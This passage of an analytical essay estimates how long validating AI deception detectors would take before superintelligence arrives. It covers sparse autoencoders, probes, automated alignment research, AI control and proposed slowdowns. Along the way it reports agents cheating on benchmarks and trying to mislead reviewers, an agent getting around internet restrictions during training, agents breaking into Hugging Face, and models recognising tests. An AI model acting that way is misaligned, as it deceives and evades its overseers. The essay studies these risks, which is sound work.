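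About 18 months passed between the first prominent results and this report. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise describes SAEs as the field's hot topic for a year and a half, and adds that few studies in that time rigorously compared them with standard methods. Most measured things like how well the SAE reconstructed the model's activity. The comparison itself could have taken less than 18 months, because much of that time went into building better SAEs before anyone had shown that they were the best tool for a practical job.

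Evidence since then has been mixed. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. *AuditBench*, from the same month, found that SAEs gave auditors little benefit on any type of model. But Anthropic still uses them, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes trying SAE features as a practical auditing tool alongside other interpretability methods.

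These uses are compatible with the negative results. Researchers can use an SAE to decide what to investigate even if it is wrong fairly often, because they will check what it finds in another way. Certifying that a model is not deceptive is much more demanding, and a little over three years after the first prominent results, no one has shown that SAEs can do it.

DeepMind was able to validate its linear probe on harmful requests quickly because people can usually tell whether a request is harmful by reading it, so the team could label thousands of examples. For deception, deciding on the labels is most of the problem. Validating a deception detector will probably remain slow until labeling becomes easier, however good the probes become.

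### The next model

Each model encodes information in its own way, so researchers have to retrain and retest probes and SAEs for every new one. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* (2026) puts the time between Anthropic's releases at a month or two and criticizes the fact that outside testers get only days. If a finding takes six months to validate, Anthropic may release three or more newer models in that time.

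Some encouraging evidence suggests that methods carry over to new models. Cooney and colleagues tried their four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When the models had been told to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones. On models trained to lie, which are closer to the danger that companies care about, only the AI judge that read the written reasoning stayed accurate. A detector could therefore pass an easy test on every new model while researchers still didn't know whether it would catch a model with a hidden aim.

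When a repeated test gives a different result, interpreting it also takes judgement. The larger effect in Opus 4.7 could mean that its good behaviour depended more on recognising tests, or that the intervention disturbed the new model more. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reviewed a late draft of the assessment and commented that the work had been done under time pressure and that questions about recognising tests remained open. An AI reviewer's comment is not strong evidence, but Anthropic also said the matter was unresolved.

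### How many errors a decision can bear

The acceptable error rate depends on what happens after a detector flags a model. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a claim with at least 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal. They think current methods fall well short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

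Suppose a model gives 100,000 replies, of which 1 in 1,000 is deceptive. With the corrected figure, Apollo's probe would catch about 73 of the 100 deceptive replies. It would also flag 999 honest ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real. With the original figure of 96%, the share would be 9%. The correction therefore raises the number of missed deceptive replies from 4 to about 27, but barely changes how far an alarm can be trusted.

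The probe could be useful if an alarm only means that a person reads the reply. Reading the 1,072 flagged replies at five minutes each would take about 89 hours, or a little over two working weeks. But no company would stop using a valuable model because of one alarm with a 7% chance of being right. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.07%.

Showing that a detector is that accurate takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on n honest replies, one can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.07% therefore requires about 4,300 honest replies with no false alarms. Cooney and colleagues' main test set has about 5,000 replies, roughly half of them honest. The honest replies come from only 64 different instructions to be honest, so many are probably similar and provide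 less evidence than the same number of unrelated replies.

Sample size is a bigger problem for judgements about whole models. To show that an audit wrongly flags fewer than 5% of benign models, auditors would have to examine about 60 benign models without a false alarm. The overt-saboteur exercise included only two. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that a detector must be shown to be reliable before anyone takes a major step such as pausing deployment based on its results, especially if the model's behaviour gives no other sign of a problem.

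Setting the threshold could take an afternoon or many months of argument, and no good record exists of how long companies spend on it. Collecting the data needed to justify the threshold probably takes longer.

### Amodei's target

Amodei published his essay on 24 April 2025, a date inferred from Gülen (2025), *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*. In it he set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The two statements are consistent if the 2027 goal is a step towards the more reliable method. He worried that powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the method was ready.

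Anthropic has made more use of interpretability since then. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, was its first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out a model's internal mechanisms. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for a user and that, according to interpretability analyses, it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. That awareness would be hard to detect from behaviour alone.

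Interpretability is still a long way from reliably detecting most problems. On *AuditBench*, an investigator using interpretability tools averaged below 50% even on the models where the tools helped most, and even with ten guesses. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

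Anthropic will almost certainly miss the target if "by 2027" means by the start of that year. If it means by the end, the company has about a year left, and progress would have to be much faster than it has been since the essay. The longer forecast of 5 to 10 years could still prove correct.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below are in calendar time, at roughly the pace of human researchers who already have some help from AI. They don't include any further speedup from AI labour.

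| Estimate | Duration | What is validated | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 month | One finding on one model, with the tools and test models already available | Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, released about two months apart |
| Middle | 16 months | One kind of detector, including an independent check and tests on verified lies | Apollo's probe, from early 2025 to June 2026 |
| High | 60 months | A method that can be trusted on new models | SAEs, still unproven after more than three years |

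The low estimate assumes no surprising results. Anthropic got an unexpected result from Opus 4.7 and released the model before fully explaining it, so a month may be enough time to run the tests but not to settle the question.

The middle estimate could be too long or too short. A team that began checking Apollo's probe on the day it came out could probably have found the error within weeks, and building better test models might have taken a few more months. But the 16 months ended with evidence that the probe did not work on models trained to lie. Validating a reliable detector might take longer, because it would have to pass every test, while one good counterexample is enough to reject a method.

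The high estimate, 60 months, is the least certain. SAEs have already taken more than 36 of those months and may never be reliable enough. Sixty months is also the short end of Amodei's forecast, counted from April 2025. A new method could be easier to validate because researchers now know to compare it early with simple probes, and the test models already exist. But if nobody finds a way to label deception that a model does not reveal in its reasoning, even 60 months could be too short.

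## Would the validation fit inside the interval?

AI can shorten validation only as far as the slowest steps allow. Let V be the time validation takes at human pace, s the share of that time that AI cannot shorten, and k the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. The calendar time is then

T = V × (s + (1 − s)/k)

If V is 18 months, s is 0.3 and k is 10, validation takes about 6.7 months, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below 5.4. Lowering s to 0.2 would shorten validation more than any increase in k, to about five months.

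Nobody has measured s or k for validation, so these values are only illustrative. The part that AI can't shorten might include waiting for a training run to finish, getting people to agree on which replies count as deceptive, and persuading a company to accept an error rate. As a rough check, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding 100 times as fast makes AI research in general only five times as fast, which corresponds to an s of about 0.19. The figure for validation is probably higher, because so much of the work is getting people to agree.

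### How often it would finish in time

Lifland's estimates, published with AI Futures Project in December 2025, imply about a 70% chance that the time from an Automated Coder (AC) to superintelligence (ASI) is long enough for a one-year validation programme, and about a 40% chance that it is long enough for a three-year one. The model's output before his adjustments gives 74% and 57%.

The table applies the formula to the low, middle and high durations and to the 18-month example, with s = 0.3 and k = 10. The last column assumes AI becomes dangerous as soon as it is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and the interval starts with AI 2027's superhuman coder (SC). Kokotajlo and Lifland do not publish those percentages, which come from putting their inputs into the formula that reproduces their published times.

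| Time at human pace | With AI help | Shortest possible | Fits between AC and ASI (Lifland) | Fits between SC and SAR (AI 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11 days | 9 days | Nearly always | 85% |
| 16 months | 5.9 months | 4.8 months | More than 70% | About a third |
| 18 months | 6.7 months | 5.4 months | More than 70% | About a quarter |
| 60 months | 22 months | 18 months | A little over half | About 2% |

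AI 2027's median time from SC to SAR is 0.3 years, or 3.6 months. The validation in the 18-month example would not fit in that time even with unlimited speed-up. With k at 10, s would have to be about 0.11 for the validation to finish in 3.6 months. With the FutureSearch forecasters' median of 0.55 years, the validation has a roughly even chance of finishing in time.

These figures assume that the work starts on the first day of the interval and that AI immediately speeds it up tenfold. Both assumptions are generous. A company might take months to recognise that it has an AC, and any delay adds directly to the total. If the company took three months to start, the 18-month example would finish after almost ten months.

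### Why months alone mislead

The AI labour that speeds up validation also speeds up the development of new models. Let u be the uplift on all AI software research. During validation, developers make as much software progress as people alone would make in u × T. If AI sped up every part of validation by the same factor u, then u × T would equal V, and the finding would be as out of date as it would without AI. If AI can't shorten some of the work, the finding will be more out of date.

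| Uplift on AI software research | Speed-up of the faster part of validation (k) | Calendar time for the 18-month example | Software progress meanwhile, in human-only years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18 months | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 11.7 months | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.7 months | 2.8 |
| 25 | 100 | 5.5 months | 11.5 |

The table holds uplift constant, but in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast it keeps rising. With their central inputs, if validation began when the SC arrived and took 6.7 months, software would advance in that time by as much as humans without AI would advance it in about nine years. If AI already speeds up software research by a factor of 1.5 to 2, that is four and a half to six years of progress at today's pace. The company would have validated its deception detector on an SC but would want to use it on a system well beyond an SAR.

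It could instead repeat a standard set of tests on every new model. With AI help, tests that would otherwise take a month take 11 days. At an uplift of 25, software advances in that time by about as much as humans alone would advance it in nine months. That gap is much smaller, but a much more capable model may deceive people in ways the standard tests do not cover.

### Starting earlier, and with less

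Starting before the interval helps most if people begin with the work that AI will not be able to speed up. In the 18-month example, that work takes 5.4 months. If they finish it before the interval begins, AI can do the rest in about five weeks. If they instead spend those 5.4 months on work that AI could have done quickly, the remainder takes about six months.

Before an AC exists, the company could agree on error rates, build models with known secrets and settle what counts as a lie. It can't test a model that nobody has trained yet, so some of the slow work has to wait. A head start still shortens long programmes a lot. If people begin a 60-month programme 20 months before the AC arrives and work on an even mix of tasks, AI can help finish it about 15 months into the interval, compared with 22 months without the head start.

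A small budget has the opposite effect. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that much alignment research needs the same programming, computing power and data as other AI research, so the two compete for them. Suppose validation gets a tenth of the AI labour that would have given a k of 10. If speed is proportional to labour, k falls to 1 and validation still takes 18 months. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the returns to parallel labour implies that a tenth of the workers would do the job about half as fast, which gives a k of 5 and a total of 7.9 months.

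Less computing power would slow the experiments as well. If having only a tenth of the compute cut the pace to 60% of normal, as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's informal poll of safety researchers, the project would take about 13 months instead of 7.9. That is more than a year, so it would miss the deadline in more than 30% of Lifland's cases.

### Can AI do the work?

The most encouraging evidence concerns problems that a computer can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents were given ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each method on a small open model, which took about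 30 minutes on a single chip.

The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions. Their overall score was a geometric mean, which fell to zero if the score on any benchmark did not improve, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues kept a further benchmark hidden, and on all ten problems the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced almost all of the behaviours in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

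Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same benchmarks. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best score was the highest of about 150. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, which is a fairer comparison.

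In a test closer to the real problem, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than half a doubling of algorithmic efficiency by the conversion Cunningham and colleagues use. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a method would still work after several years' worth of progress.

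Reducing a bad behaviour also differs from validating a claim about a model's internals. People had chosen and checked the benchmarks that the agents optimised against, and checking is the hard part when a benchmark is meant to measure a hidden aim. Chen and colleagues warn that unknown failures have no benchmarks, and that some failures may appear only after AI has worked on a task for days. Testing for those would take many long runs, so s might rise as models become more capable. Chen and colleagues suspect that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities for this reason.

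Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research with no score to optimise. They took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

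The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken servers and running hundreds of experiments. They also wrote literature reviews that impressed the reviewers, and their initial hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers. But they abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests, and one that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

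One question, close to the subject of validation, was how to detect when a model for tabular data is working on data unlike its training data. The agent tried six statistics of its own design, some based on the model's internal activity, and concluded that the internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". An automated validator that reasoned this way could reject a good interpretability method just because its own first attempts had failed.

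AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about both papers.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same problems, so the choice of model and tools probably doesn't fully explain them. Stronger models may still do better, and these agents were not the strongest available by November 2026.

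The two studies are compatible. Agents can make rapid progress once somebody has decided how to measure success, but they are much worse at deciding whether the evidence answers the question. AI could therefore already do much of the rerunning, altering and counting in validation. For now, people would still have to choose the right test and interpret unexpected results, which adds to s.

### Can people trust the result?

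Using AI to validate interpretability looks circular, because people want interpretability partly to find out whether they can trust AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people should try to automate safety research anyway. He expects safety research to take too long if AI speeds up capabilities while safety depends on a few slow human researchers. He aims for AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which should be easier to build safely than superintelligence.

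Carlsmith's optimism depends on how people can check the work. They can judge some research by whether a number improves, and some by testing its predictions in experiments. For other research, they can do little except think about whether it is right. He puts much of interpretability in the second group, along with ordinary science, where people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. He would automate that research first and use it to improve methods for checking the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them.

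The danger is greatest if the AI is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues an aim of its own. It might then sabotage the research or withhold its best work. Carlsmith thinks the first AIs capable of this research might not scheme, or that people might detect and prevent scheming. As a last resort, people could use a scheming AI for work they can check very thoroughly, which he says "should scare us". He thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it riskier to assume that later models will behave well, though it does not show that they are scheming.

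One advantage of validation is that people can keep the answers secret. If they train some models to hide an aim and leave others alone, they don't have to tell an AI that tests a detector on them which are which. Chen and colleagues similarly used the operating system to keep their hidden benchmark out of their agents' reach, but they still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, though eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

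Keeping answers secret protects only the tests that have answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even AI with no hidden aim could convince people that a dangerous model is safe. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py".

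Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine the evidence. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-five chance of wrongly clearing a model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail if it is, the chance is at least 5%. Copies of one AI are likely to share assumptions, so a large k produces many more studies but may not add much confidence.

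Carlsmith replies to a version of this worry by pointing out that capabilities research also needs reliable judgement, so companies have strong reasons to solve the problem. Several LessWrong commenters on Carlsmith's essay doubted that this would be enough. One argued that companies can eventually judge capabilities by revenue and can recover from mistakes, while a mistake about alignment might be permanent. Capabilities research might therefore be inherently easier to automate, which Carlsmith agreed was very possible. The argument is strong because it implies that u could rise well before k does.

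Another commenter raised a problem that applies directly to validation. If an AI reviewer finds a flaw in a study, a person can usually confirm it, but if it finds nothing, nobody can confirm that it missed nothing. Carlsmith thought this was no worse than asking AI for a better model design, where people also cannot know what it failed to suggest. The comparison seems weak for safety, because missing a flaw in a deception detector could lead a company to release a dangerous model, while missing a better design only slows progress somewhat. Researchers could plant mistakes to measure how often the reviewer misses flaws that people can invent, but not how often it misses the kind that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

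Both sides would keep people involved, and human checking takes time. A commenter objected that research that still depends on people is not really automated, so it may not speed up enough. Carlsmith answered that people could review the work while it continued and step in only if they found a problem.

If AI does its part of the 18-month example ten times as fast and people need three days to check each day of its work, much as in the AI 2027 scenario, the total rises from 6.7 months to 10.4 months. Checking while the AI works, as Carlsmith suggests, reduces it to 9.2 months. For the 60-month programme, checking afterwards raises the total from 22 months to almost three years, which would fit inside the interval in only a little over 40% of Lifland's cases.

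## Could the interval be lengthened on purpose?

AI Futures Project's current forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. On Lifland's December estimates, the longest validation programme, with careful human checking, has about a 40% chance of fitting between an Automated Coder (AC) and superintelligence (ASI). Deliberately lengthening that interval by one year would raise the chance to about 50%, and by two years to about 70%. This assumes that the delay adds the same amount of time however fast takeoff would otherwise have been.

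### A ten-year delay

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes a much longer slowdown, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, the scenario's authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening.

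Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the main steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

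The deal then bans rapid progress driven by automated AI research. Companies can still train better systems, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. They have to publish their training methods, and regulators steer them towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because chips are easier to guard than ideas. This weakens the feedback loop behind the fastest takeoffs. AI can still do research, but companies can't immediately use its discoveries to build a much more capable successor.

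In the mid-2030s, both countries cap AI at the level of top human experts, which is close to TED-AI. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment until about 2040, so much of the added time comes when AI can already do research. Those five years are about as long as the 60-month validation programme would take at human pace, without help from AI. One of the scenario's authors, commenting on *AI 2040*, said the plan relies largely on having a huge amount of time with roughly human-level AI.

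For safety, the plan at first relies mainly on control, which means security measures that should hold even if an AI is misaligned. Researchers keep the AIs in guarded data centres and have AIs from other companies watch them. They use these AIs to build more trustworthy ones, then use those to look for systems whose safety people can prove. If they haven't solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue.

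Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that three months would be nowhere near enough to solve alignment, and that even a year probably would not be. A misaligned AI might hide the problem, developers might have to restart several training runs, and safe designs might take longer to train. He thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. He finds a few years plausible with a billion aligned AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people. Solving alignment as a whole is a much larger job than validating one interpretability finding.

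Interpretability has only a supporting role in the plan, as one of several ways to make expert-level AI honest, along with better data and redesigned training. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough supplement with a plan for a company that has much less time. The supplement's central scenario assumes little progress in interpretability. In that scenario, researchers have a poor method for decoding "neuralese", the reasoning a model does in internal numbers instead of words, and some tools that help explain the results of behavioural tests.

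Another part of the plan could help interpretability more. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, argues that a slowdown lets developers accept a "safety tax", a loss of efficiency in return for a safer design. For example, both countries could ban neuralese and use more computing power to make up for lost performance. If future models had to reason in words, researchers would have a better chance of building test cases for deception detectors, as Cooney and colleagues did.

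### Objections to the plan

AI Futures Project paid a consultant to criticise drafts of the scenario, then asked for a post about the remaining objections to accompany the launch. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. One objection was that most people could not understand and consent to such a change so quickly, and the consultant had advised removing every date after the start of the deal. *Introducing Plan A* partly answers this by saying that the final intelligence explosion comes soon after the handover only for the sake of the story, and that people should give the AIs until 2100 if they need that long to be sure superintelligence is safe. The objection still partly applies to validation, because nobody knows how long validation will take, and a deal with a fixed end date would give researchers another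 deadline.

The consultant also thought the scenario treats a race with China as the default and might help bring one about. Both governments may become cautious anyway as AI disrupts politics at home, and a treaty would be more robust if it built on domestic regulation. Kokotajlo has accepted part of this and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so he expects slowing American progress to slow China's too.

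The last objection is that the scenario assumes a fast takeoff too readily. AI's test scores have risen much faster than its effects on the world, and large groups of clever people sometimes fail to make progress together, so large groups of AIs might fail too. If so, the interval may already be long, and a drastic deal would gain less. Kokotajlo denied being uncritical about this, citing his forecasting record and the fact that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than AI 2027 predicted. He also argued that speeding up research inside AI companies is probably AI's most important real-world effect. This is a good reply to the point about slow effects elsewhere, since takeoff begins inside those companies, but it does not settle whether millions of AIs would make progress together.

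### Shorter delays

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a much shorter delay, "an extra year or two". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators do not lengthen the interval by themselves, though they might find a problem that leads a company to stop.

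Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much time political support would make available for safety work:

| Plan | Time available | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | Strong international cooperation |
| B | 1–3 years | The US government secures a lead |
| C | 2–9 months | The leading company uses its own lead |
| D | Very little | A small team works inside a company that gives it minimal support |

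Amodei's year or two is similar in length to Plan B, although he also wanted companies and other countries to cooperate.

In Plan C, a company uses its lead over its rivals for safety work. If it is six months ahead, it can stop improving its AI for up to six months before they catch up. The 18-month validation example takes 6.7 months with AI help, so it would fit only if the lead were near the top of Greenblatt's range. The 60-month programme takes 22 months with the same help and would need Plan B. Either could start before the pause, but validation would also have to share the time with other safety work.

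The company shouldn't use its whole lead for a pause. The alignment roadmap reserves some of it so that AIs can proceed carefully after people hand the work over to them. Even so, the roadmap warns that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C.

A company could also let its rivals overtake it. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* lists this as a possible outcome for an imaginary developer, alongside a coordinated pause of more than four months. The company could then put all its resources into safety and offer the results to the new leader. But few chief executives would give up the lead, and the new leader might not use its work.

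### The pauses of 2026

The pauses companies have actually made were much shorter. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported the same month that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

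OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests it had lifted at least part of the pause by then.

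Two weeks is just long enough for the standard tests that take 11 days with AI help, but far short of 6.7 months. The pauses also probably lengthened the interval by less time than they lasted, because the August pauses covered only some kinds of training and other research could continue.

OpenAI's September pause was broader, but it also stopped work needed for validation. Researchers can't test a deception detector on a model they aren't allowed to evaluate, and they can't use that model as a research agent without tools. A pause designed to help validation would stop training of more capable models while letting researchers study existing ones under tight security.

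The pauses are still evidence that a company will accept some delay after a visible failure, but they are weaker evidence about what it would do if the only sign of a problem came from interpretability. An AI that hides its aims well would not cause an incident like the one at Hugging Face until it was too late.

### What stands in the way

A company can pause alone only until its rivals catch up. Longer delays need government action, but the Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The Plan A team acknowledged in Axios' *First look* that Congress is gridlocked and relations with China are tense. Kokotajlo still thought it worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

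Verification is a problem even if both governments want a deal. By one of the project's estimates, a competent covert project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at about 20%. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains quite uncertain.

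Publishing research makes this problem worse. The same author estimates that a covert project could use 38% of all capabilities progress if companies published their methods, compared with 7% if they kept them as secret as possible. But publishing would also let outsiders check safety claims and, as *Total research transparency would be nice* argues, let people learn which research is dangerous and stop doing it. Countries could also revise the rules as they learned more.

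A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement worried that someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make inspections of large data centres useless. They wanted legal limits on sharing AI research. Kokotajlo replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to assess risks, though he was open to them if there was enough political support. Another commenter preferred to slow algorithmic progress by restricting the supply of chips, which they thought might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

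The deal might also collapse. Another of the scenario's authors gives it about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, there is about a 30% chance that this happens in the first five years. In *AI 2040*, the most useful years for automated safety research come after that, in the second half of the decade.

A failed deal could leave the world worse off than no deal. Kokotajlo expects that companies would by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so the takeoff that followed would be faster. To address this, the plan would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, neither country could easily defend data centres so close to its rival, so each would destroy its own as it left. *Plan A by AI 2040*, an independent review, expresses uncertainty about how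 risky it is to let computing power grow, and predicts that the limits on the growth of robots and chips will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

### When a pause helps most

A pause after the AC arrives should help validation more than an equally long pause before it, because AI can do more of the work and researchers can study models closer to the dangerous ones. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the example of a long pause before the invention of the transformer, which researchers might have spent studying systems that nobody went on to use. By default, the alignment roadmap would have a company pause once its AI can automate both AI research and safety work, a level closer to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) than to an AC.

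The roadmap includes a guess at the size of this advantage. If AI labour speeds up AI research by a factor of x, it speeds up safety research by x^0.6. When x is 3, a six-month pause gives about 12 months' worth of safety research at human pace. When x is 15, the roadmap's figure for a superhuman coder (SC), the same pause gives about 30 months' worth.

The advantage of waiting for better AI is probably smaller for validation. If AI can't shorten 30% of the work, as in the 18-month example, a six-month pause allows about nine months' worth of unaided work when AI doubles the speed of the rest. When AI makes the rest ten times as fast, the pause allows about 16 months' worth, which is less than twice as much. The total can't exceed 20 months' worth, however fast AI makes the rest.

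The case for pausing earlier is that a later pause may be more dangerous or may never happen. AI that can automate safety research might also be able to sabotage it, and if control measures would fail at that level, a company should pause sooner. A company also gives up less by pausing early if it has a large lead, or if its rivals depend mainly on copying its models and would slow down with it. Much of the slow work, such as agreeing on acceptable error rates, does not need advanced AI.

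That last point is weaker than it looks, because people can do the slow work while training continues. An early pause also uses up political support and the company's lead, and gives others time to accumulate chips. Plan A says a slowdown that comes too early could do more harm than good, but expects even a crude one to be better than none. It gives a 20% chance of a great future with no slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown and 95% if the plan is carried out well. These are the author's personal estimates, but they suggest that how people use the time matters at least as much as when the pause begins.

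The danger of missing the right moment to pause is harder to dismiss. AI 2027's forecast gives a median of less than four months from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and the alignment roadmap predicts that companies will tend to go past the point where they should stop. It recommends measuring progress towards that point and planning the pause in advance. A company would need a test that gives an answer quickly. OpenAI's criterion for self-improvement would be too slow because it takes several months to meet.
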